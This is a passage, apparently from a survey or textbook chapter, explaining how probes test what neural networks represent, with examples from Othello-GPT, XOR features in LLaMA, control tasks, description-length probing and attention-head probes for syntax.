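A well-known disagreement over the board game Othello depended on this kind of recoding. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as E3 or F4, with no rules or picture of the board.

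The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games could not explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

They then tested whether the activations encoded the board, using probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. They still got more than 25% wrong on the untrained network, so their accuracy on the trained one evidently did not come from the probes alone. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation had no simple linear form.

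Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the same network, but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player at that step, instead of black or white. The lowest error at any layer fell to 0.4%.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Linear, Nanda and colleagues | black, white, empty | 25.0% |
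| Linear, Nanda and colleagues | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

The two sets of labels differ by an exclusive-or. Black discs are "mine" and white discs "yours" at odd-numbered steps, and the labels swap at even-numbered steps. Here m is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t is +1 for odd steps and −1 for even ones.

| Step | Owner | m | t | m × t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
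| Odd | yours | −1 | +1 | −1 | white |
| Even | mine | +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| Even | yours | −1 | −1 | +1 | black |

Colour is the product of ownership and turn, just as the subject's number was the product of *a* and *b* in the cabinet sentences. A nonlinear probe can therefore compute colour from ownership and turn, but a linear probe cannot.

About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be wrong on half of the remaining 47%, or about 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes for colour had about that error rate, so they had probably learned which squares were occupied and little else.

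Interventions support the new labels. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip the ownership of one disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the more elaborate edits Li and colleagues made using nonlinear probes. Some of the network's attention heads also alternated between odd and even moves, as one would expect from a network that tracks ownership. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), reported linear probe accuracies of 90.8% to 99.5% across layers for "mine" and "yours", and its probe succeeded even in a single-layer network.

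The linear probe for colour correctly indicated that colour has no direction of its own in Othello-GPT, but that doesn't mean the network doesn't track the board linearly. A linear probe tests whether the code is linear for the labels the analyst chose, so a failure could mean that the code is nonlinear or that the analyst chose the wrong variable.

Even the right labels do not fully explain how the network chooses its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, all the legal moves could increasingly often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few empty squares remain. Editing the network's representation of the board in these late positions still changed its predictions as expected, so the network seems to use that representation alongside some other method.

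### Codes without a single direction

Some features cannot be turned into a direction by relabelling. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, found that language models including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Moving a model's activations around the circle predictably changed its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, so the circles affect the output.

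Linear probes capture only part of the structure of a circular feature. Suppose a network represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle. A straight line can separate any single day from the other six, so seven linear probes, one per day, would all score perfectly. Those results would suggest seven separate features and would not reveal the order of the days. A linear probe trained to predict the day's number, from 0 to 6, would explain only about 66% of the variance, because the first and last days are neighbours on the circle but six apart in number. No linear probe could perfectly separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. Engels and colleagues call such features linear because they occupy a small linear subspace, here a plane, and nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension.

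Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector, can use a stranger code. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that networks of this type, called GRUs, distinguish positions in a sequence by magnitude instead of direction. Researchers call these "onion" representations because of their layers. A single number is enough to show how one works. Let two stored items, s₁ and s₂, each be +1 or −1, and let the network store

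h = s₁ + 0.1 s₂

The sign of h gives the first item. The four possible values of h are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, and the second item at those values is −1, +1, −1 and +1 respectively. No single cut-off separates the −1s from the +1s, so a linear probe for the second item gets at most three of the four right. A decoder that reads the first item, subtracts it from h and takes the sign of the remainder gets all four. If regular rescaling does push transformers towards storing information as directions, such codes may be less common in transformers.

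Syntax raises a different difficulty because it concerns relations between words. Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for parse trees, which show how the words of a sentence depend on each other. Their structural probe transforms word vectors linearly, and the squared distance between two transformed vectors should match the number of steps between the words in the tree. Squared distance is a quadratic function of the activations, although the probe is often called linear. White and colleagues (2021) used kernels to make the distance nonlinear without adding parameters. One kernel predicted the trees better in every language they tested, so at least part of the syntactic information seems to be in nonlinear form.

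The survey by Lee and colleagues lists further cases. Three language models represented the numbers in two-digit additions in a spiral, and LLaMA3 70B represented the periodic table the same way. In GPT-J and OLMO 7B, relations between words that often occur together, such as countries and capitals, had linear forms, but researchers found none for rarer pairings such as companies and their chief executives. This last result is hard to interpret because the models may not have learned those facts.

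### Fitting any labels at all

A linear probe can also succeed when there is nothing to find. Suppose a layer has d activations and a researcher has d + 1 examples with arbitrary labels, +1 or −1. The probe must satisfy

w · hᵢ + c = yᵢ for i = 1, …, d + 1

Fitting a linear probe on d activations to d + 1 examples means solving d + 1 equations with d + 1 unknowns, the d weights in w and the constant c. The equations have an exact solution if the examples are in general position, meaning that no flat surface of dimension d − 1 contains them all. With 4,000 examples and 4,096 activations, a linear probe can therefore fit any labels, including coin tosses.

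The risk continues past d + 1 examples. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that at 2(d + 1) points, a linear rule can separate exactly half of all possible labellings. For 4,096 activations, that is 8,194 examples. The four sentences about keys and cabinets are a small example with d = 2. Lines can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings of four points in general position in a plane. For those sentences, the two exceptions were the exclusive-or and its reverse.

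Testing a probe on held-out examples exposes the most obvious problem, memorisation. A probe that has memorised coin tosses will get only about half of the new ones right, however well it fitted the old ones. Alain and Bengio warn that measurements from an overfitted probe are meaningless, and recommend giving the probe fewer activations when a layer has too many.

Held-out tests do not show whether a probe succeeds because of what the network learned. In an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio's probes misclassified 8% of test images at the input but only 2% after a few layers with random weights, an improvement that could not have come from learning by the network.

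Test accuracy can also be misleading if the training and test sets are not independent. Suppose a dataset contains five true and five false statements about India. If all five true statements and three of the false ones end up in the training set, the probe may learn that statements about India are true. It would then get both test statements wrong, since they are false. Balancing the whole dataset before splitting it means that any chance imbalance in one part is reversed in the other, which can push test accuracy below 50%.

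### Exclusive-ors that nobody asked for

This flaw came to light when Marks (2024) tested a claim by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Shah had suggested that when a language model represents two features linearly, it may also represent their exclusive-or linearly, even without an obvious use for it. Marks thought this absurd and set out to refute it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*. He took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with negated versions, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then used linear probes on a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B to detect whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but didn't do both.

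Linear probes decoded that combination with near-perfect accuracy on held-out statements, even though nobody would expect the model to need it. Marks reported the same result for every pair he tried and conceded that Shah had been right.

Marks trained the probes on 80% of about 1,500 plain and 1,500 negated statements. Each vector had 5,120 numbers, more than the number of training statements, so the probes could have fitted any labels. After readers asked why some control scores were below 50%, he recognised the problem with the split and reran the experiment on 10,000 inputs of another kind. By Cover's count, a linear probe could still fit about 99% of all possible labellings of that many points. The held-out scores matter more than the fit, and memorisation alone does not explain near-perfect held-out scores.

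The model's training seems to have been necessary for probes to detect the exclusive-or. When Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but they scored no better than 75% on their exclusive-or, which a linear rule can achieve by getting three of the four combinations right. One reader tried a similar test on another model, using sentiment labels from Amazon reviews, and also got no higher than 75%. That looks like a failure to replicate, although the reader called the result tentative and the setting not exactly comparable.

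If such combinations are common, they could make any linear probe unreliable. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for *a* on data in which *b* never varies. In those data, the exclusive-or of *a* and *b* always matches either *a* or its opposite, so the probe gives both directions equal weight if they are equally prominent. If *b* later takes its other value, the exclusive-or reverses relative to *a*, the two contributions cancel, and accuracy falls to chance.

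In practice, linear probes often do better than that. Marks's own probe for truth, trained on statements beginning with "Alice", worked on those beginning with "Bob", though transfer from plain to negated statements was less reliable. A likely reason is that activations vary less along the exclusive-or directions. If *a* varies twice as much along its direction as the exclusive-or does along its own, a probe that weights each direction in proportion scores 4a + a = 5a in training. After *b* changes, the score is 4a − a = 3a, which still has the right sign.

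*Compressed Computation* (2025) found a comparable imbalance in a small artificial network. Linear readouts could recover both a feature and an exclusive-or, but the largest readout weight was 4 for the feature and about 13.3 for the exclusive-or. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it would tend to favour the feature.

It is uncertain why the exclusive-ors appear. One proposal in the discussion of Marks's post is that a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because both rely on the same attention heads. If that difference were consistent, a linear probe could recover the exclusive-or, and the linear standard would count it as something the model knows even if the model didn't use it.

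### Reading the neighbouring words

A probe may also succeed because the activations preserve much of the input. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) tested whether BERT's vector for a word also identifies the neighbouring words. Many researchers had assumed that a probe given one such vector could not infer anything from the rest of the sentence, and so could recover grammatical structure only if BERT had already worked it out.

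Their probes, choosing from a vocabulary of 8,282 words, named the next word correctly 62.3% of the time at the best layer, and the previous word 51.2%. The best accuracy was 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three positions away. At BERT's input layer, before attention had moved information between words, accuracy was only 6% to 12%.

In the paper's title, "linear context" means word order in the sentence. The probes were nonlinear, with one hidden layer of 64 units, so these figures do not show how much a linear probe would recover. Linear probes have the same problem, however, because a weighted sum can combine clues from several neighbours. If the vector for "record" also encodes that the previous word was "the", a probe can learn to label "record" a noun, even if BERT never represented parts of speech.

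Kunz and Kuhlmann call this possibility the context-only hypothesis and argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should first rule it out. Testing the probe on held-out sentences can't rule it out, because "the" precedes nouns in those sentences too. Comparing the results with those from context-free word vectors can't either, because those vectors carry no information about the neighbouring words in a given sentence. An untrained network that mixes words together is a stronger baseline, but the trained network may beat it just by preserving information about the neighbours better.

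Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that even a probe from a weaker family may have learned the task rather than decoded an answer that was already there, unless someone can prove that it could not have learned the task from the examples it received. They knew of no such proof and expected one to be difficult, because researchers lack a definition that separates learning from decoding.

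## When has a nonlinear probe done the work itself?

With a definition that separated learning from decoding, researchers could tell when a nonlinear probe has computed a property that the network had not. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this distinction is false. They think probing should estimate how much information the activations contain about a property, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

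### The case for the most accurate probe

Like any decoder's, a probe's average penalty is H(Z | R) plus an error term D that is never negative. Subtracting the penalty from H(Z) gives

H(Z) − penalty = I(Z; R) − D

Every probe therefore underestimates the mutual information unless D is zero, and the probe with the smallest D comes closest. An estimate from a particular test sample can still be too high by chance. But a complex probe cannot find information that the activations lack, because its weights are the same for every sentence and only the activations differ. By this standard, a linear probe that fails on the exclusive-or of *a* and *b* has just given a poor estimate of the mutual information.

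Pimentel and colleagues applied their method to a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the best. In English, a word's part of speech had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. BERT's activations reduced this to 0.23 bits, and fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, reduced it to 0.39 bits, which gave BERT an advantage of 0.16 bits. In theory, this advantage cannot be negative, because BERT's activations also identify the word. But the estimate was negative in six of the eleven languages, reaching −0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning to identify words from a limited training set, so even the best of 50 probes was partly measuring how easy the information was to extract.

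### Activations that lose nothing

A perfect probe would not have this problem, but its results would say nothing about the network. Suppose that different inputs always produce different activations. Some function then recovers the input X from the activations R. Since the network computes R from X, and this function computes X from R, the data processing inequality applies in both directions:

I(Z; X) ≥ I(Z; R) ≥ I(Z; X)

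The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about any property as the input does. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion and add that a perfect probe would provide insights about language rather than the representations.

They assumed that activations are always distinct, on the grounds that there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove it for a large class of language models. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. Their theorem concerns the function from a prompt to the last token's final vector, and it has these conditions:

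- The network is a decoder-only transformer, in which tokens receive information only from themselves and earlier tokens, and each layer has at least one attention head.
- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out functions with kinks.
- The initial weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution.
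- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, all prompts produce different vectors with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues prove this by treating the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a real-analytic function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving them the same vector. Training preserves this result because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot squash a region that has volume into a set that has none.

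An engineer could force a collision, for example by giving two tokens identical vectors. The theorem also doesn't cover rounded weights or the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In practice, Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions among about 5 billion pairs of prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, both above the collision threshold of 0.000001.

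Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until the network produces the observed activations. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. However, it needs the activations at every token. The last vector alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

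*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are invertible only for a restricted set of inputs. Many of their operations can map different vectors to the same result, so an input optimised to reproduce a model's output may not resemble the original. Mutual information still fails as a measure of knowledge, because real prompts belong to the set for which the models are invertible.

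The theorem also covers networks before training. The last vector of a randomly initialised transformer contains as much information as a trained one's about whether the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural. An unlimited decoder could reconstruct the phrase from either vector and then parse it. Nikolaou and colleagues note that a probe's failure cannot mean that the information is missing. By the same reasoning, a powerful enough probe can succeed even if the network did nothing useful with the information. Interventions face a similar problem when analysts may re-describe activations in any way they like.

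### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the 45 real tags in proportion to their frequency. The word keeps that tag throughout the training and test sentences, so if "cabinet" draws the tag for a past-tense verb, every "cabinet" has that tag. No rule of grammar predicts the tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

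Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, with these results in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

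The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on real tags but by 21.6 points on random ones. Reducing it to ten units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and nearly quadrupled its selectivity. Dropout, a common constraint that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

They also tested whether probes could find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigned each vocabulary word to always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so it learned an arbitrary rule slightly better than grammar. A simpler probe, which multiplied pairs of activations from the two words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. Selectivity can't show whether the extra 3.3 points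 on grammar come from information that the simpler probe missed or from the hidden-layer probe's greater capacity.

Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language includes memorising words. They point out that a lookup table with no trained weights is the best solution to the control task. They also consider the task unnatural because it gives each word a single label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. They instead keep the real labels and replace the representation with a less informative one, such as context-free word vectors. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent if the control is random. But that argument is about estimating mutual information, which is the same for every injective network.

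### Work that random labels do not detect

Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, but not the other work it can do. Suppose a probe receives only the activations *a* and *b* from the cabinet example, whose product gives the subject's number. The control task assigns each of 1,000 nouns a label by coin toss, and the probe has to predict the label of the subject. The two activations have only four combinations, which is too few to identify the noun, so every probe scores about 50%. On the real task, the linear probe scores 75% and the nonlinear one 100%, which gives them selectivities of 25 and 50 points. The nonlinear probe has the highest selectivity possible here, even though it did the multiplication itself.

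Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. The example contradicts this if "encodes" means that the network has already computed the property. High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe succeeded by memorising words, which is a useful but much weaker conclusion.

Low selectivity is ambiguous too, because control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags at ELMo's first contextual layer and about 65% at its second, probably because the first layer makes words easier to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself to supply the tag. This probe got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other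 tests suggested the opposite.

Researchers can design control tasks for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an activation vector from a model's written reasoning would recover the correct answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a vector's position. One control gave all vectors at a position the same random label, which a probe could learn only by identifying the position. Another shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but broke any other link between vectors and labels. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone cannot explain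 these probes' success, though some other shortcut might.

### Charging for the effort of learning

Description length accounts for how hard a probe is to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has both activations and labels and must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. If the labels are easy to predict from the activations, a short message is enough.

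In their online code, the two parties agree on a type of probe, a training method and a starting point. The sender transmits the first block of labels without using a probe. Both parties train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With n labels of K possible kinds, and blocks ending at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the length in bits is

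L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Each term is the probe's total penalty on a block it has not yet seen.

Suppose a researcher compares a trained network with an untrained copy by fitting a probe to each, using 800 sentences with singular or plural subjects. Both probes eventually reach the same accuracy, but the one on the trained network learns faster.

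| Sentences | Bits per label, trained | Bits per label, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | 210 | 390 |

According to Voita and Titov, a probe's accuracy at the end of training is not substantially higher for trained networks than for random ones, and earlier researchers had to shrink the probe or its training set to see a clear gap. Description length needs no such adjustments because it includes the effort of learning, which V-information leaves out.

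Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending the labels without any learning would have taken about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
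| Second contextual layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

With the context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on context. The real tags still took far fewer bits to encode, because they follow patterns that a probe can learn from relatively few examples.

On the real tags, the first contextual layer has higher accuracy and a shorter description length, but the second has higher selectivity, at 7.9 points against 5.6. The answer to which layer "knows" more about parts of speech therefore depends on the measure, even when the probe and data stay the same.

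### What the code leaves out

The online code is only one way to measure description length. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which charges explicitly for the probe's weights:

L = KL(β ‖ α) + average penalty on the labels

Here α is a distribution over weights that both parties agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term measures, in bits, how far β is from α. Weights that need less precision take fewer bits to send, so the code favours simple probes.

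The variational and online codes ranked the ELMo layers the same way but gave different lengths. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Blier and Ollivier, who found that variational codes often give loose bounds and online codes much tighter ones. In Voita and Titov's experiment, however, the variational code was shorter in all six comparisons. For real tags at the first contextual layer, it took 85 kilobits and the online code took 96. An absolute description length therefore means little without the coding scheme. Comparisons within one scheme are safer, and Voita and Titov report that theirs were stable across ten probe settings.

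A deeper problem is that description length excludes whatever the two parties agree on in advance. If they agreed to use a probe that already contained a complete grammar parser, the message could be very short even though the probe did most of the parsing. Ordinary probes also have built-in abilities. A two-layer probe may learn to multiply *a* by *b* from a few examples, which would give a short code for a product the network never computed. Description length measures how easily a given probe learns to find the answer, so it doesn't show how much of the computation the probe performs.

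### Every level of complexity

Pareto probing, which Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids choosing a single level of probe complexity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, describe it as a compromise between advocates of simple and complex probes. Researchers train many probes, plot their accuracy against their complexity, and keep each probe that no other beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. These probes form the Pareto curve.

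Hewitt and Liang's results can illustrate this if we measure complexity by accuracy on random tags. They list nine part-of-speech probes, including three with dropout, and five of the nine are on the curve.

| Probe | Random tags (complexity) | Real tags (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 64.0% | 97.0% |
| Linear with dropout | 67.3% | 97.1% |
| Linear | 71.2% | 97.2% |
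| One hidden layer | 92.8% | 97.3% |
| One hidden layer with dropout | 93.4% | 97.5% |

Accuracy rises by half a point along the curve, while complexity rises by 29.4 points. The curve is flat enough to conclude fairly firmly that a simple probe could extract nearly everything the best of these probes could, so there is no need to decide which probe is right.

The curves for two layers can also cross. Suppose one layer stores the subject's number directly but unreliably, so that every probe scores 90%. Another stores it as the product of *a* and *b*, so that a linear probe scores 75% and a two-layer probe 100%. The better layer depends on the probe, so the plot doesn't establish which one knows more. Averaging over each curve would give a single ranking, but that ranking would depend on how heavily we weight each level of complexity.

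Researchers also have to choose how to measure complexity. They could count hidden units, limit the size of the weights or use accuracy on random labels, and each could give a different ranking of the probes. In the example with only *a* and *b*, linear and nonlinear probes both score about 50% on random labels. They are therefore equally complex by that measure, and the plot does not show the nonlinear probe's multiplication.

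### Testing the decoder before trusting it

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a layer's input a decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output. They studied convolutional networks, which process images in small patches. Their score, R², is the share of the input's variance that the reconstruction captures. They compared trained layers with random ones, mainly using a linear decoder, and tested whether their results depended on the choice of decoder.

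To check that decoder, they also used a neural network decoder with a hidden layer 1, 4 or 16 times as wide as the output of the layer being decoded. They applied these decoders to 60 cases, which covered four layers from each of five networks, with each network given trained weights, random weights and weights optimised for reconstruction in turn.

The saturation test compares the scores of the two widest decoders. If they differ by less than 0.01, extra capacity has stopped helping, and the score is probably close to the most that this type of decoder can recover. Spiridonov and colleagues required at least 80% of cases to pass, but only 63% did. Every layer without a real bottleneck passed, compared with only 44% of those that have fewer outputs than their inputs have main directions of variation. The scores for these bottlenecked layers are lower bounds.

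The shuffled-target test pairs each output with the wrong input patch and trains the decoder on these false pairs. Passing required R² on held-out data to stay below 0.1 in at least 90% of cases, but only 58% met the limit. Average R² was 0.107 for the second-widest decoder and 0.124 for the widest. Shuffling removes the link between each output and its patch, so a held-out score well above zero is surprising. It may mean that predicting an average patch also raises the score, in which case the test measures more than memorisation.

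Both tests failed the standards that Spiridonov and colleagues had set in advance, so they based their conclusions on differences between trained and random layers. Replacing the linear decoder with the widest one changed these differences by a median of 0.010 and at most 0.061. They therefore treat effects below about 0.01 as too small to distinguish from the effect of decoder choice.

The comparison also shows why the amount of input a network preserves is a poor measure of learning. In 10 of 13 networks, less of the input could be recovered with trained weights than with random ones, averaged over layers. A network that classifies images can discard details that do not affect the class.

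### When the choice changes the conclusion

For two of the 20 layers that Spiridonov and colleagues checked, the linear and widest decoders gave opposite results on whether training had made the input more or less recoverable. These reversals may be small. In a separate experiment, they could compare results with a correct answer, because they used black-and-white patches of nine pixels, which have only 512 possible patterns, and calculated the information exactly. They had to add noise to the outputs, because otherwise each pattern would have produced a distinct output and every encoder would have preserved all the information.

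They then compared encoders trained on a classification task with random ones. In 67.8% of pairs, the linear decoder correctly identified which encoder preserved more information. The nonlinear decoder did so in 76.6% of pairs, and the best possible decoder in 90.1%. When the linear and nonlinear decoders disagreed, the nonlinear one was therefore right more often. The best possible decoder still made mistakes because R², unlike mutual information, gives more weight to parts of the input that vary a lot.

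Nonlinear probes raised the scores without changing the conclusion in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026). The models read about someone turning left or right in a room and had to predict which object the person would see. The probes predicted the direction the person was facing after each turn. They scored higher on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was trained on images as well as text, than on the text-only LLaMA2-7B. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose up to layer 20 and then declined. Nonlinear probes were more accurate for both models, but the ranking and the rise and fall across layers stayed the same.

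Other spatial studies found different gaps between linear and nonlinear probes. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) predicted the latitude and longitude of cities from two language models. Nonlinear probes consistently did better, especially for GPT-Neo, but both kinds supported the claim that the models represent location. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes matched nonlinear ones in recovering relations such as "above" and "left". That was an easy test, because prompts such as "The cup is above the table" state the relation outright.

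Yang and colleagues' task is harder because the direction a person faces depends on all the turns so far. A model could add up the turns itself, or it could only store them in a form that lets a nonlinear probe add them up. The nonlinear probe would raise both models' scores even if they only stored the turns, so a stable ranking does not show that either model worked out the direction.

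## Should the network's own later layers set the standard?

Activations affect a network's output only through its later layers, so on this argument a decoder should be able to extract whatever those layers can extract and nothing more. A nonlinear probe that works out someone's direction by adding up their turns is then a problem only if the later layers cannot do the same. If they can, a model that has stored only the turns can still work out the direction later.

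Neuroscientists have long made a version of this argument. Ivanova and colleagues report that many of them used only linear decoders because they considered this the most faithful model of how one brain region reads another. Ivanova and colleagues accept it as a reasonable approximation for many purposes, but warn that the real readout is often nonlinear. Many computations in dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, are nonlinear, so a brain region may be able to use information that a linear decoder misses. Most steps from one network layer to the next are also nonlinear. The argument is often used to defend linear probes, but at most layers it therefore favours other decoders.

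### A probe built like an attention head

In 2022, Pimentel and colleagues turned this argument into a rule they call the architectural bottleneck principle. To measure how much information a component of a network could extract from the activations it receives, researchers should train a probe with exactly the same structure as that component. The last component is usually a linear step, so the probe at the last layer should usually be linear, as Alain and Bengio recommended. At other layers, the probe should have the same structure as whatever component comes next.

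They tested the principle on parse trees. In the kind they used, every word has one parent, and the main word's parent is an artificial root. In "Dogs bark", the parent of "dogs" is "bark", whose parent is the root. They copied the attention head, the part of a transformer layer that sets how much each word draws on every other word. No other part of a transformer has access to several words at once, so they considered the attention head the bottleneck for any use of syntax.

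Their probe works as follows:

1. It multiplies each word's activation vector r by two matrices, K and Q, which gives two shorter vectors of 64 numbers each.
2. It scores word j as a possible parent of word i by multiplying the matching entries of two of these vectors and adding up the results: α_ij = (K r_i) · (Q r_j).
3. It converts the scores for each word i into positive weights that sum to 1: w_ij = e^α_ij / (the sum of e^α_ij′ over all candidates j′).
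4. It multiplies the weights of all the links in a tree, and divides by the sum of the same product over every possible tree. The result is the tree's probability.

An attention head performs the first three steps. The fourth turns its weights into a guess about the whole sentence.

Suppose the probe gives "dogs" a weight of 0.7 for "bark" as its parent, 0.2 for the root and 0.1 for itself. It gives "bark" a weight of 0.6 for the root, 0.3 for "dogs" and 0.1 for itself. The correct tree scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The only other possible tree makes "dogs" the main word and scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The correct tree's probability is its share of the total score, 0.42 / 0.48, or 87.5%, which gives a penalty of 0.19 bits. A sentence with 15 words, the average length in the English data, has 15¹⁴ possible trees, or about 29 million billion. A theorem about graphs lets the probe calculate their total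 score without listing them.

Training adjusts K and Q from random starting values. To estimate the uncertainty before seeing any activations, Pimentel and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on vectors that encode only each word's position. This probe could learn where links usually fall but not which words they join.

English activations contain an estimated 31.2 bits of information about a sentence's tree, based on a neural parser more powerful than the attention-head probe. The probe extracted most of that information.

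| Network | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

A more constrained version, modelled on Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, extracted at most about 23 bits. It uses the same matrix for K and Q, so "bark" as the parent of "dogs" gets the same score as "dogs" as the parent of "bark", although at most one of these links can be right. An attention head doesn't have this restriction. By the architectural standard, the structural probe was therefore too strict and missed about 5 bits.

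The attention-head probe could also extract most of the syntax in Basque, Tamil and Turkish, but it could not do so from an untrained network with BERT's structure. Training had evidently put syntax into a form that an attention head could extract.

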